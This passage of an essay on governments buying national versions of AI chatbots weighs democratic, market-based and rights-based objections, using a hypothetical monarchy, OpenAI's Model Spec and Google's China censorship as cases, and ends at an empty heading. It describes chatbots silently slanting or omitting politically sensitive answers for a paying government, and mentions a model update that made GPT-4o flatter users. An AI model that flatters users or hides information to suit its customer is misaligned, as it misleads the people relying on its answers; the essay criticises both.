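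*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests a four-stage process for the vote: educate the public about AI, collect its proposals, let a smaller body draft the text in private, and put the draft to the public for ratification. Private drafting is compatible with the requirement that people can see what they authorise, as long as they see the finished text and the rejected alternatives before they vote. A single yes or no on a long document would be crude, though, and voting section by section would let people accept the rules on dialect while rejecting those on history. It is also unclear who should vote. Supporters of this view usually refer to citizens, but Habermas's principle covers everyone affected, which would include the foreign nationals who make up most of the UAE's population.

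The audit depends on access, and OpenAI's partners currently can't inspect its underlying systems. The auditor would at least need to question both versions without the company or the ministry choosing the questions. It would also have to repeat the tests after updates, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, an American proposal in Tech Policy Press, separates the roles in a similar way. A council would select three model constitutions for two-year terms from a pool that includes public submissions with at least 100,000 signatures. A federal agency would evaluate the models trained on those constitutions but would have no say in selecting them. In a national purchase, the auditor should be outside the government, since the government is the customer.

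When the agreement expires, Danes would go back to a global version whose values they never authorised either. That may still be the better default, because a foreign company's chatbot is not presented as speaking for Denmark. If the national version continued by default, a government that liked it could avoid holding another vote.

No government with an agreement on record is reported to have put a model's values to a vote. Most can't be faulted for this, because they bought chips, accounts or training. The reported Emirati version would need all five terms if it ever became a product for residents.

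### The designers of the procedure are unauthorised too

Somebody has to decide how many seats the committee has, who may sit on it and what counts as a genuine disagreement. If values need authorisation, those decisions seem to need it too, and so would the procedure for authorising them. Beltoft and colleagues concede this, citing the political theorist Jon Elster's observation that the authority needed to legitimate a founding cannot exist before the founding.

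In Denmark the regress can reasonably stop at parliament, which Danes already elect and can replace. Parliament could set the first rules by ordinary law, and that law would be as legitimate as its tax laws. Later rounds could revise the procedure as well as the values, provided the designers had not made their own rules unchangeable. The simulation treats a fifth of newly settled provisions as "core" and closes them to challenge. A real constitution that protected its voting rules in this way would make the objection much harder to answer.

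The monarchy has no elected body to start the process, so its ruler would design the consultation, choose the participants and decide which opinions to keep. Beltoft and colleagues say the worst outcome is "participation washing", in which the deciding body collects people's opinions and ignores them. They admit that this is hard to prevent by design. A ruler who has no authorised way to start can still buy chips, dialect support and access, but he can't claim that his people chose the political content of a national version.

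### A majority can vote to silence a minority

Suppose 80% of a country's voters approve a specification that requires the chatbot to leave out a religious minority's account of its own persecution. The voters have seen the text and may contest it, and the specification expires in two years. The procedure seems to have authorised the kind of omission it was supposed to prevent.

Recording minority positions helps, but less than it appears to. Under the Danish proposal, the minority's wording would appear in the constitution beside the majority's, and an auditor could notice if the same group lost every time. But the people who deploy the model could still have it follow only the majority's wording, and pupils would then never hear of the minority's position. The purchase agreement therefore requires the chatbot to mention the disagreement in its answers. A majority could vote down that requirement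 too, unless something prevents it from doing so.

The four conditions limit what a majority can authorise. People cannot contest or reverse a choice if the chatbot hides criticism of it, so a majority that authorised such hiding would destroy the basis of its own authority. This rules out the monarchy's silent recasting, even if most residents voted for it. It probably also protects the religious minority's account, at least where the persecution involves public policy.

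Even with this protection, a majority could vote to withhold information about contraception, or about a small sect's beliefs, because everyone would still be able to debate and repeal the decision. Beltoft and colleagues would block much of this by treating human rights as settled from the start. That is sensible, but human rights would then bind voters whether or not they agree, so the authority of those rights must come from something other than the vote. The view based on individual rights starts from this point.

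## The view that money should not buy political voice

According to the third view, some things should not be bought or sold, and political voice is one of them. A contract with a published text, a vote and an expiry date would still be objectionable on this view, because it would still be a purchase.

Suppose the ministry in the hypothetical monarchy pays a foreign company $20 million to change how its AI presents the insult law, without telling users. Either side could have refused, and both are happy with the deal. Economists would usually count that in the deal's favour, so anyone who objects has to explain what is wrong with a trade that both parties want.

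### Walzer's blocked exchanges

Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* that every society has blocked exchanges, which are trades it rules out because the goods involved should not be for sale. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of his chapter on money, includes political power among these goods, since citizens may not sell their votes and officials may not sell their decisions. It also lists the freedoms of speech and the press, human beings, criminal justice, marriage rights, the right to leave the community, and exemptions from military service and jury duty.

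Walzer thinks each kind of good should be distributed for its own reasons. Punishment should go to the guilty, and political power to people who have persuaded their fellow citizens. A rich man does his neighbours no wrong by buying a yacht, but if he buys the mayor's decisions, he governs his neighbours without having persuaded any of them. Replying to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin in The New York Review of Books, Walzer wrote that people typically complain that a good has been "usurped and tyrannically controlled" by those who hold some other good. The monarchy's ministry seems to fit this description, because it uses money to get agreement that it should have had to win by argument.

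But residents already buy chatbot answers through monthly subscriptions, just as they buy newspapers whose owners have political opinions. Dworkin objected that complaints like Walzer's cannot settle anything definite without further assumptions about which sphere each good belongs to. Chatbots make his objection harder to rebut, because they are only a few years old and no society has settled whether their answers are more like newspaper articles, lessons or products. So although Walzer's theory explains well why votes are not for sale, it can't show that chatbot answers belong in the same category.

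### Satz's four marks of a harmful market

The philosopher Debra Satz avoids this problem by looking at the people in a trade rather than the meaning of the good. In *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of her 2010 book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, she describes four marks of a harmful market. Two concern the people trading. They may have weak agency, which means they know too little or others trade on their behalf, or they may be vulnerable, which leaves them at the mercy of the other side. The other two marks are extreme harm to individuals and extreme harm to society. A high score on even one can make a market "noxious".

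Weak agency fits the monarchy's purchase best, because the ministry and the company sign the contract but the residents get the answers. Satz's examples include child labour, where parents make the bargain and children do the work. In an interview, *I am Debra Satz, co-host of the 'Philosophy Talk' radio show*, she adds dictators who borrow money on behalf of their populations. She also discusses a proposal to pay poor countries to take toxic waste. Its defenders said that both countries would gain, but two critics she cites, Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, called this a "cheat" because the people living beside the dump might lose badly. The claim that the $20 million contract leaves "the monarchy" better off has the same flaw, since it holds only if the resident who asked about the law is not counted.

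The resident also lacks information, since she does not know that anyone recast the answer. Satz says we can reasonably worry about weak agency even where no serious harm follows, and one of her examples is a market in information that leaves out relevant views on a pressing political issue. The marked omission is better in this respect, because the resident at least knows that something is missing.

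Vulnerability is harder to find in these deals. Satz has in mind people who sell a kidney because they are destitute, or buyers who urgently need something that only a few suppliers have. A small state that wants one of the best models has very few suppliers to choose from and may have to accept a product it cannot inspect. This makes it vulnerable to the company but doesn't explain why it would ask for political content. A Gulf government with money to invest is hardly desperate. Residents are vulnerable only if they have no other good source.

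Most recast answers would not cause an individual extreme harm by Satz's standard, which requires destitution or the loss of a basic interest. A person who reads a flattering account of the insult law usually suffers neither. But the recast answer omits that courts in the monarchy have jailed people over social media posts. A resident who asks the chatbot whether she can safely share a joke about the ruler might conclude that she can, when the penalty is up to five years in prison.

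The last mark, extreme harm to society, covers markets that undermine people's ability to deal with one another as equals. Satz notes that media and education markets shape people and may make them docile, whereas a market in apples doesn't change the apples. In a later essay, *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets* (2023), she lists media and news markets among those that need special attention. A general assistant that much of a population consults could shape people in the same way, though experiments are needed to establish whether it changes what they believe.

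Satz gives vote selling as the clearest case of a market that harms a democracy. She offers two reasons for banning it even if, as the economist James Tobin remarked, any good graduate student could prove that it benefits both buyer and seller. First, the poor would be more likely to sell, so the rich would end up with most of the power. Second, a vote is part of a joint decision about the common good, so a seller trades something she does not fully own. The second reason holds even if everyone is equally rich and well informed.

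Both reasons assume a democracy. They would count heavily against an Estonian government that paid for favourable answers before an election. They are weaker against the monarchy, where residents have no equal share of power for the purchase to distort. The part of Satz's theory that condemns bought influence most firmly therefore applies least to the governments most likely to buy it. Her more general idea of equal standing still applies to the monarchy, since it requires only that people can make claims on one another without having to beg.

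Satz would choose the remedy according to what makes a market noxious, and she does not conclude that every noxious market should be illegal. If the problem is weak agency, the first remedy would be better information, such as publishing the model's instructions and marking its omissions. A ban might also backfire. If American companies could not sell a tuned model to the monarchy, the ministry could retrain an open-weight one, and no outside company's rules would apply.

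Most of the agreements on record do well on the same four criteria. Malta's citizens chose to take a course and got the same chatbot as subscribers elsewhere. An Estonian teacher who asks for a chatbot that is better at Estonian has no reason to fear that somebody has traded away her political voice.

### Wenar on rulers who sell what is not theirs

Satz's phrase about trading an asset one does not fully own raises the question of whose money the ministry is spending. Wenar (2008), in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, asks a similar question about oil. Many countries with rich natural resources have poor populations and repressive governments, and Wenar blames a rule of international trade under which whoever controls a territory by force may sell what lies beneath it. His argument has five steps:

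1. A country's natural resources belong to its people. The main human rights treaties say so, and 151 of the 192 UN members had ratified at least one of the two he cites.
2. Nobody may sell property without some authorisation from its owner. A thief can hand your watch to a buyer, but the watch is still yours.
3. A people can authorise a sale, even by keeping silent, only if they can find out about it, can stop it without severe cost, and are not under extreme manipulation by the seller.
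4. In the most repressive countries, people lack at least one of these.
5. Rulers there sell what is not theirs, and the companies that buy from them receive stolen goods.

Wenar's main example is Equatorial Guinea, where President Obiang sold most of the country's oil to American companies and spent $55 million on a sixth private jet while three-quarters of the population was malnourished. Wenar's test for step 4 is whether a country has the worst possible score, a 7, on either of Freedom House's scales for political rights and civil liberties. By that test, more than one in eight barrels of oil imported by the United States was stolen.

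His standard is low. Citizens need not manage the oil or even take an interest in it, just as most shareholders ignore the company they own, but they must be able to find out how it is managed and object. An unelected advisory council could be enough, provided that people can protest without fear of prison. Some libertarians reject step 1 and ask why oil should belong to a nation instead of to whoever owns the land. Wenar answers that resources can pass into private hands through a valid law, but not through a seizure of power.

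Wenar's argument is about selling resources. Neither he nor Yew and colleagues, who compare AI with oil, make the extension to chatbots that follows. If the oil belongs to the people, the money paid for it should too, and a ruler who spends that money is acting as the people's agent. An agent may spend the owner's money unwisely without stealing it, but if he spends it on deceiving her about his own conduct, he is using her property against her. The third step makes the problem worse, because people under extreme manipulation by a seller cannot authorise his sales. A ruler who pays for the silent recasting with oil money is therefore using the proceeds of past sales to make residents less able to authorise the next one.

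Recasting one law falls far short of extreme manipulation, which Wenar illustrates with hypnosis, brainwashing and North Korea. The first two conditions matter more in practice. Residents cannot know what their money bought if they cannot read the contract, and they cannot stop the purchase if they risk jail for complaining. A ministry might reply that it acts in their interest, or that they are too poorly informed to judge. Wenar anticipates both replies, arguing that serving an owner's interests does not excuse selling her property without permission, and that a regime cannot plead the people's incompetence if it caused that incompetence. A ministry would cause such incompetence by hiding the jurists' criticism.

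The UAE differs from Equatorial Guinea in that its citizens have clearly gained from their oil. Computer Weekly cites a report by BTI, a German project that rates political systems, which found an exceptionally competent administration and a strong social consensus, based on prosperity, that the ruling families have the right to govern. But Wenar's second condition requires that citizens can object safely. Computer Weekly also cites Human Rights Watch, which says the country has jailed scores of people under laws used to silence critics, and this suggests that many Emiratis could not.

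The extension is weaker where the money comes from taxes. Wenar notes that rulers with oil revenue don't need to raise taxes, and so don't need to account to taxpayers. A parliament that approves a budget line for a school chatbot has had the chance to refuse it. And when the company bears the cost, as in the first phase of Chile's agreement, no public money is involved.

### The comparison with oil companies

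Yew and colleagues instead use oil to ask what states lose when foreign companies sell them "sovereignty". In the first half of the twentieth century, British and American oil companies obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East through concession agreements. Aramco, then an American company, called its work in Saudi Arabia a partnership and hired historians to write about its part in building the nation. The monarchy welcomed these histories because they supported its claims to territory. Nvidia now also describes its sovereign AI business as a partnership and promises countries AI "leadership".

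The oil partnerships served the people at the top on both sides. Yew and colleagues report that when Iranian oil workers tried to form independent unions, the foreign companies and the country's political elite both treated them as a threat to national security. The workers were like Satz's third party, because neither signatory represented their interests. Similarly, a resident who wants to know what a ministry has asked a chatbot company to do may find that both the ministry and the company want to keep it confidential.

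Governments that later owned the oil had less control than they had hoped, because they often lacked the expertise to scrutinise what the companies did. A government that buys a model it cannot inspect has the same difficulty checking what it paid for. Residents are even less able to check, since they depend on that government to do it.

Yew and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect, because oil companies paid governments for a resource, whereas AI companies say they supply one. They add that AI companies may also take data, land and electricity, and they cite a 1962 UN resolution that requires peoples and nations to exercise sovereignty over natural resources for the well-being of the people. Their argument comes closest to Wenar's here, but they apply this requirement to what foreign companies extract rather than to what a ruler buys with the proceeds.

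### Rich and poor states

If adaptation costs money, rich states can buy more of it. This complaint is separate from those about residents and applies even to harmless adaptation. Suppose any national version costs $40 million, about what Thomson Reuters spent on its whole Thomson project. The countries below are invented, and the figures are illustrative.

| | Rich country | Poor country | Small poor country |
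|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Income per person | $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| National income | $500 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost per resident | $4 | $4 | $40 |
| Cost as a share of national income | 0.008% | 0.4% | 4% |

The first two countries pay the same amount per resident, but the burden is 50 times heavier in the poor one. Four dollars is about 40 minutes of the average person's income in the rich country and a day and a half of it in the poor one. The small poor country would have to spend about as large a share of its income as many governments spend on education, so it would go without.

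Real costs would vary somewhat between countries. People who rate a model's answers earn far less in some languages than in others. Yew and colleagues report that one annotation company, Scale, paid $21.55 an hour for German and $1.43 for Telugu, an Indian language. Human feedback may therefore cost a poor country less, though only because its own workers are badly paid. The price of computing varies less. Nvidia promotes software for building sovereign models, with licences starting at $4,500 per chip per year, and Yew and colleagues mention no discount for poor countries.

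If a poor country would have bought dialect support with the money it lacks, its farmers and pupils get worse answers than people elsewhere, which is a real injustice. But if its government would have paid to have answers silently recast to fit its political line, residents are better off without the change. Poverty may protect them from their own government's political line, though not from that of a richer state.

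Suppose two neighbouring countries dispute a border. If the rich one buys a national version of an AI model that favours its claim, the answers change only inside its own territory. If it could buy influence over the global version, people in the poor country would also read the rich country's account, and their government could not afford to respond. Critics of vote-selling fear the same result within one country. *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* calls this the plutocracy objection, that power moves towards the rich because they can better afford to buy votes and the poor have more reason to sell them. Between states, money that gives a government influence over the company itself is a greater danger than contracts for national versions.

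### Gulf money in AI companies

Gulf states have put a good deal of that kind of money into AI. MGX, the Emirati investment vehicle, bought OpenAI shares from existing shareholders in October 2025, in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion, according to Albergotti. OpenAI received no money from that sale, but it has also sought new capital in the region. Sam Altman had regularly visited the UAE on fundraising trips since 2023, and he was seeking another $50 billion when Albergotti wrote in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and xAI.

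Nobody has publicly shown that any of these stakes changed a model's answers. The claim that the UAE hoped for a chatbot with the monarchy's political line is about a version it ordered as a customer, not a demand it made as a shareholder. A minority investor normally can't instruct engineers to rewrite a system prompt. The worry is that staff might soften an answer without being asked, because a company that hopes to raise billions from a government's funds has a reason to avoid offending that government.

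A deal in the other direction, Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42, shows that investors in AI can get political concessions. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Computer Weekly that the UAE cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei to satisfy Microsoft. The American investment came with a condition about whom an Emirati firm could work with. Emirati investments may also come with conditions, but the Microsoft deal is not evidence of what MGX asked for.

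### Whether the payment or the command is wrong

If the monarchy instead passed a law requiring every chatbot to describe the insult law as a safeguard of national unity, and the company complied without being paid, the resident would read the same recast answer. China gets official values into its chatbots this way, without buying them. If the law is as bad as the contract, the third view seems wrong to blame the payment, since the government's control over the answer harms the resident in both cases.

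In *Markets without Limits*, the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend a general principle that supports this reply: "if you may do it for free, then you may do it for money", except in special circumstances. If they are right, when a sale is wrong, the act would usually have been wrong as a gift too. *Moral limits of what, exactly* draws a related distinction between objections to transferring a good at all and objections to buying and selling it. Much of the case against the monarchy is of the first kind, because the company had no right to hand over residents' access to an honest answer, whether or not it was paid.

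The comparison with votes is itself open to dispute. Christopher Freiman argues in *Vote Markets* that legal vote sales would benefit both sides, let elections reflect how strongly people feel, and not increase political inequality. Most people will find this hard to accept. But someone who agreed with him could still object to the ministry's contract because the resident of the monarchy, unlike someone who sells her own vote, has sold nothing and receives no money.

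Walzer can answer part of the reply, since he blocks certain uses of power as well as certain uses of money. In his account, officials may not enslave people, control their marriages, use punishment for political repression or censor political argument. He would therefore condemn both the law and the contract, but for different reasons. That concedes the main point, because if the law needs a separate objection, money does not explain the whole wrong.

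Payment still makes some difference. It extends a government's reach, because a small state with money can persuade a foreign company to stay when a threat to shut it out might make it leave. It also makes the arrangement easier to hide. China publishes its rules for chatbots, so citizens can read what the state demands, but the contract for the reported Emirati version is not public. Under the extension of Wenar's argument, residents who supply the money have a further complaint. One advantage of paying over commanding is that a company can decline an offer without breaking the law.

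The UAE may be using both law and purchase, since its law restricts the global version of ChatGPT and its government reportedly ordered its own version. If the account of the political line is correct, users would be notified of omissions required by law but not of the slant in the purchased version. That notice comes from OpenAI's own policy rather than the law, so it doesn't show that legal restrictions are generally more transparent. One political adviser, whom Computer Weekly did not name, expected the law to decide the matter anyway, because any limit on speech in the UAE would also apply to OpenAI.

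On balance, the reply succeeds against the claim that payment is what makes a bought political line wrong. Secretly controlling what residents learn about their rulers would be wrong even if no one paid for it. Payment can make such control easier to carry out and harder to discover, and it may also be a misuse of public money.

### Evidence that would separate money from law

Researchers could test how much payment affects a chatbot's answers by comparing four groups of countries: those that have a strict speech law and pay an AI company, those that only have the law, those that only pay, and those that do neither. They would ask the chatbot the same questions in each country and compare its answers with those of the global version. If the answers changed wherever there was a strict law, whether or not the state paid, the law would be the cause. If they also changed in paying countries without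 such a law, money would be the more likely cause.

A good pair would be two neighbouring countries with the same language and similar insult laws, only one of which has a contract. Researchers should collect the model's answers before and after the signing, and repeat the test on countries with no contract to check whether a general update to the model caused any change. They could also test whether OpenAI's models described the UAE differently after MGX first invested in the company, and whether models from companies without Emirati shareholders changed in the same way. Few states pay, and they differ in many other ways, so one result would not be conclusive. Outsiders could run these tests on products open to the public, but not on a version that only officials can use.

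For that version, the contract would be better evidence. It would help if the contract priced each part of the work, since a separate charge for political content would show that the government had bought it. The contract could also show what happens when the company declines a request to change an answer. If the company still receives full payment, the government has probably bought chips, access and dialect. If the company loses money or the government can cancel, part of the price is for obedience. Share agreements could likewise state that investors have no say over how a model answers and that no later funding depends on its answers.

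## The view that individual rights limit any national version

According to the fourth view, if a majority votes to stop a national chatbot from discussing contraception and the company complies, both wrong the woman who asks about contraception and gets no answer. This is so even if the vote was fair and the company made the change for free, because she has a right to seek that information, which neither her fellow citizens nor her government can waive for her.

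On this view, each person has a claim against the state, which may not restrict her access to information without good reason, and a claim against the company, which may not help the state do so. These claims hold no matter who chooses the model's values or who pays. Only the person herself, not a ministry, can waive them, for instance by asking for a monarchist's account of the insult law.

### The test in Article 19

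The best-known legal statement of these claims is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. It gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, and the right to seek, receive and pass on information of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, interprets the article in *General comment No. 34* (2011). Governments may never restrict the right to hold an opinion, which the committee says covers opinions about politics and history and includes the freedom to change one's mind.

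Governments may restrict the flow of information, but only if the restriction passes three tests, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Human Rights Committee* summarises:

1. Legality. A law must provide for the restriction.
2. Legitimate aim. The restriction must serve an aim on the treaty's list. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *General comment No. 34 on Article 19 ICCPR* gives these aims as the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals.
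3. Necessity. The restriction must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

The silent recasting in the hypothetical monarchy fails the first test. The insult law punishes people who insult the ruler, but it does not tell chatbots to leave out court cases, and residents cannot read an instruction in a confidential contract. If the ruler published a law requiring the omission, he would still need a legitimate aim. He could cite his reputation or public order, but the Committee considers heads of state open to criticism and has expressed concern about laws against insulting them. He would also have to identify a specific threat and show how the information is directly connected to it. It is hard to see what danger arises from telling a resident which posts have put people in prison, since she needs to know that to obey the law.

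The marked omission does only slightly better, because it passes the first test if the law behind it is public but has the same difficulty meeting the other two. Under OpenAI's policy, an omission depends on whether a law requires it, while Article 19 also requires that the law be justified. A chatbot could therefore comply fully with OpenAI's promise and still help a government violate the treaty.

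Other restrictions would pass easily, such as a published law that stops a chatbot from naming a child victim of a crime. Restrictions on Holocaust denial are harder to judge. The general comment rejects laws that penalise opinions about historical facts, but in 1996 the Committee upheld France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. In the contraception case, the majority would presumably cite morals, but the Committee says a restriction on moral grounds may not rest on a single tradition. Even if a vote showed that most people shared a moral opinion, the majority would still have to show that it was necessary to keep the information from everyone else.

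A ministry could exploit the fact that the treaty binds states and does not oblige anyone to run a good chatbot. Newspapers drop stories, and governments have long paid for advertisements that praise them. The ministry could say that it restricted nothing and merely hired a company to write something. But readers can usually recognise an advertisement, and it does not change the rest of the newspaper. In the monarchy, the company would have told the resident about the court cases if the ministry had not paid it to leave them out. That looks like interference with information she was about to receive, although the Committee was not writing about chatbots in 2011. It is more doubtful that the recasting also violates her absolute right to hold opinions, since ordinary propaganda tries to change opinions too.

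Article 19 may also help residents because the Committee reads it as including a right of access to records that public bodies hold, in any form. That would seem to cover a ministry's contract for a national version and a system prompt that its staff wrote. Chile is a party to the treaty, so the deputy who asked for the text of the OpenAI memorandum could have relied on this right.

### States and companies that the rules cover

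The treaty does not bind some of the governments whose purchases cause the most concern. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, although it still applies in Hong Kong and Macau. Among the six Gulf monarchies, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar are parties, while Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman had not joined as of 2025.

In *Article 19*, Coliver expected the general comment to be especially significant in the Middle East and Asia, which had no regional bodies to decide human rights cases. But the comment helps little in a state outside the treaty. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have joined the Arab Charter on Human Rights, which protects the right to seek and receive information, with a similar list of exceptions. The charter requires people to exercise that right in conformity with the fundamental values of society, which a government can interpret as it likes, and no working court hears complaints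 under the charter.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, fill part of the gap. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and people who are harmed should have a remedy. A company's responsibility covers the rights in the Covenant even in countries that have not ratified it, so it still applies to OpenAI in the UAE, which has not. The principles are not legally binding, however, so a company that ignores them mostly risks its reputation.

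Under the principles, a company should investigate the likely effects on people's rights before it signs a contract, use its influence over the customer, and help put right any harm it contributes to. If local law conflicts with human rights, the company should look for ways to honour them as far as it can. In the monarchy, the supplier would have to find out how courts had used the insult law. It could then refuse the silent recasting, which no law requires, and mark any omission the law requires. If the law also prohibited marking omissions, the supplier would have to consider leaving.

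### OpenAI's limits and the Model Spec

OpenAI's localisation policy of February 2026 turns some of these ideas into rules, several of them taken from the Model Spec. OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, in a version dated 29 October 2026, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared this version with an earlier one and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. The wording of those principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) therefore still appears to be current, and it differs from the February policy in a few places.

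| Promise in the February policy | Products covered | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| No use for severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance | All | Same rule, with more examples |
| No use for targeted or scaled manipulation or exclusion, or for eroding civic participation | All | Same rule, plus a statement that humanity should control how AI is used and shaped |
| Protection of privacy | All | Same |
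| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Direct-to-consumer | Same |
| Localisation does not override binding rules or change the balance of facts | Direct-to-consumer | Makes an exception for legal compliance |
| Each answer marks legally required omissions and any added information | Direct-to-consumer | Promises transparency about significant changes, but not in each answer |

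The exception for legal compliance could matter a great deal if the monarchy passed a law requiring every chatbot to describe the insult law as a safeguard of national unity. The February policy would forbid ChatGPT to change the balance of facts, while the Spec might let it comply. OpenAI probably intended the two texts to agree, since the policy accepts omissions that the law requires. But neither text settles which promise prevails when a law requires praise rather than omission.

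The promise to mark added information would require ChatGPT to label a sentence about national unity if the law forced it to insert one. But a government can also change an answer by replacing "critics" with "agitators", which neither adds nor removes a fact. Only the promise about balance covers that. In March 2026 OpenAI described a related commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. System messages are the company's own standing instructions, and the commitment does not mention changes made in post-training.

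Mowshowitz also noticed a change in how OpenAI describes its "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. The older version mentioned applicable laws, but the new one puts more emphasis on preventing violations of them, which he considers a bad change. In a country with an insult law, a top-level instruction to obey the law could conflict with the lower-ranking instruction to be objective.

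OpenAI warns that its models do not yet fully reflect the current Spec, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, flatter users excessively, although the Spec discouraged this. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Similarly, if many users in one country gave a thumbs-down to criticism of their government, training on those ratings could soften the model's answers without any official asking for it.

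### Users of a version built for a government

OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to also keep the promises it makes to direct consumers, but does not require them to.

This may leave out the Estonian pilot, because ChatGPT Edu looks like an organisation's subscription. OpenAI announced the pilot in the same post as the promises, so readers would assume that the promises apply to it. The company could easily remove the doubt by confirming that they do.

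The gap is clearer when a ministry builds its own public assistant. The Spec ranks instructions in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The ministry would be the developer and the resident the user, so the model should normally follow the ministry when their instructions conflict. Objectivity is a user-level default, which a developer can override with an explicit instruction. If the ministry told the model to defend the insult law and the resident asked for both sides, the model would give her the defence unless a higher-level rule prevented it.

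OpenAI justifies this freedom by trusting that developers who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, because annoyed customers can switch banks. But a ministry does not compete with other ministries, and residents may have to use its assistant to apply for a permit.

The main remaining protection is OpenAI's red line against "targeted or scaled" manipulation. A slanted assistant for a whole population would be scaled, but OpenAI would decide whether it counted as manipulation. OpenAI also says users can always use its consumer products for a transparent experience. That helps only people who suspect a slant and can access ChatGPT, not someone who reads a letter drafted with the reported Emirati version.

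The rights view would extend the consumer promises to every general assistant that serves the public, whoever the customer is, because a resident's claim is no weaker when a ministry signs the contract. An exception would make sense for tools that openly speak for a ministry.

### Tone and substance in a border dispute

OpenAI's rule that localisation may change tone but not substance is hard to apply to a disputed border. Iran and the UAE both claim three small islands in the Gulf, Abu Musa and the two Tunbs. Iranian forces landed on all three on 30 November 1971, two days before the UAE was founded, and Iran has controlled the Tunbs ever since. Iran and the emirate of Sharjah had made an agreement on Abu Musa that left both claims open. The UAE calls the islands occupied, while Iran says they were always Iranian and that Britain had wrongly kept them from it.

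A version for Emirati users could give the islands their Arabic names and call the surrounding water the Arabian Gulf, as people in the UAE do. Iranians would object to "Arabian Gulf", but a reader would not learn anything false about who controls or claims the islands. The rule should allow these names as a matter of language.

If the version also gave the Emirati case in five sentences and the Iranian case in one, it would break the rule even if it contained every important fact, because OpenAI promises to preserve the balance of facts as well as their substance. The word "occupied" is more difficult because it sounds like a choice of tone but implies that Iran has no right to be there. The best solution is to attribute the word. If the chatbot says that the UAE considers the islands occupied and that Iran disputes this, an Emirati user sees the term her government uses and knows that it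 is her government's.

Competing claims are harder to attribute on a map than in text, because the mapmaker has to choose a colour for disputed islands. A neutral colour and a note would work, unless the law forbids it. India, for example, makes it an offence to publish a map of the country that does not match the official one. Where such a law applies, ChatGPT would have to follow it and tell the user that it had done so.

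The rule also assumes that the global version is balanced. If it neglected the Emirati case, the UAE would have a fair complaint, and a strict ban on changing the balance would preserve the mistake. The remedy is to correct the global version, so that readers in Tehran also see any Emirati evidence that deserves more space.

### Google's notices in China

The nearest precedent for OpenAI's omission notice is the one on Google's censored Chinese search engine. Google launched google.cn in January 2006 and removed results that the authorities would not accept. When it removed results, it told users at the bottom of the page that local laws, regulations and policies had kept some from appearing. In February, the company defended the compromise before the US Congress, partly by arguing that users would know about the censorship. It also kept Gmail and its blogging service out of mainland China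 because it did not want to hold users' private data there.

OpenAI's notice should be more informative than Google's, which used the same sentence whatever Google had removed. OpenAI's would identify the type of information without disclosing the information itself. But a chatbot's answer reads like a complete account, while a page of search results is plainly a selection.

Google's experience also shows that omissions can add up to a political position. An image search for Tiananmen on google.cn produced mostly tourist photographs, while the global site showed the tanks of 1989. Google had not inserted any propaganda, but the remaining results were misleading. Similarly, an account of the insult law without the cases or the criticism would make the law look uncontroversial. A good notice should therefore appear next to the affected passage and warn that the omission changes the overall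 impression.

In January 2010 Google reported that hackers from China had tried to get into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and announced that it would stop censoring its search results. That March it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. By then the notices had run for four years, so the Chinese government was apparently willing to tolerate vague ones. But in 2012, when Google began warning mainland users which search terms were likely to break their connection, the authorities blocked the feature, and Google withdrew it by the end of the year. OpenAI's promised notices are more like these specific warnings, so some governments may resist them.

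### Values that users choose for themselves

If the claims belong to individuals, it seems odd for a ministry or a company to choose one set of values for all of them. A stronger form of the view would let users choose the values themselves, within limits. A devout user could ask for advice that starts from her religion's teaching and her neighbour could ask for secular advice, but both would get the same facts about the insult law.

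The Model Spec already does this in part. Users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Infobae reports that the model should not infer one merely from what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz reproduces an example in which a user who has called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what both supporters and critics think of it, without slanting the news towards his party. By the same reasoning, the model should not treat a user's address in Seoul as a request for the South Korean government's account of the Dokdo islets. Users can also change their minds, since a later instruction overrides an earlier one.

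In a version built for a government, however, the ministry's instructions outrank the user's. Under the stronger view, the user's would come first on contested values. A ministry could publish its preferred values as a profile, which residents could accept, switch off, or replace with one from a church, a university or a newspaper. The facts and the rules against harming others would stay the same under every profile.

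The main weakness is that most people keep the default settings. If the ministry's profile were the default, most residents would read the ministry's version. The company could make everyone choose at the start, but many would pick whatever came first on the list. Some would choose a profile that only confirmed what they already believed, although they would at least know they had chosen it.

In the monarchy, switching off the official profile could be dangerous, because a record of it would interest the police. The company would have to keep users' settings away from the government, which is harder if the model runs in the state's own data centres. The right to privacy therefore matters as much here as the right to information.

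### The objection that the limits are foreign

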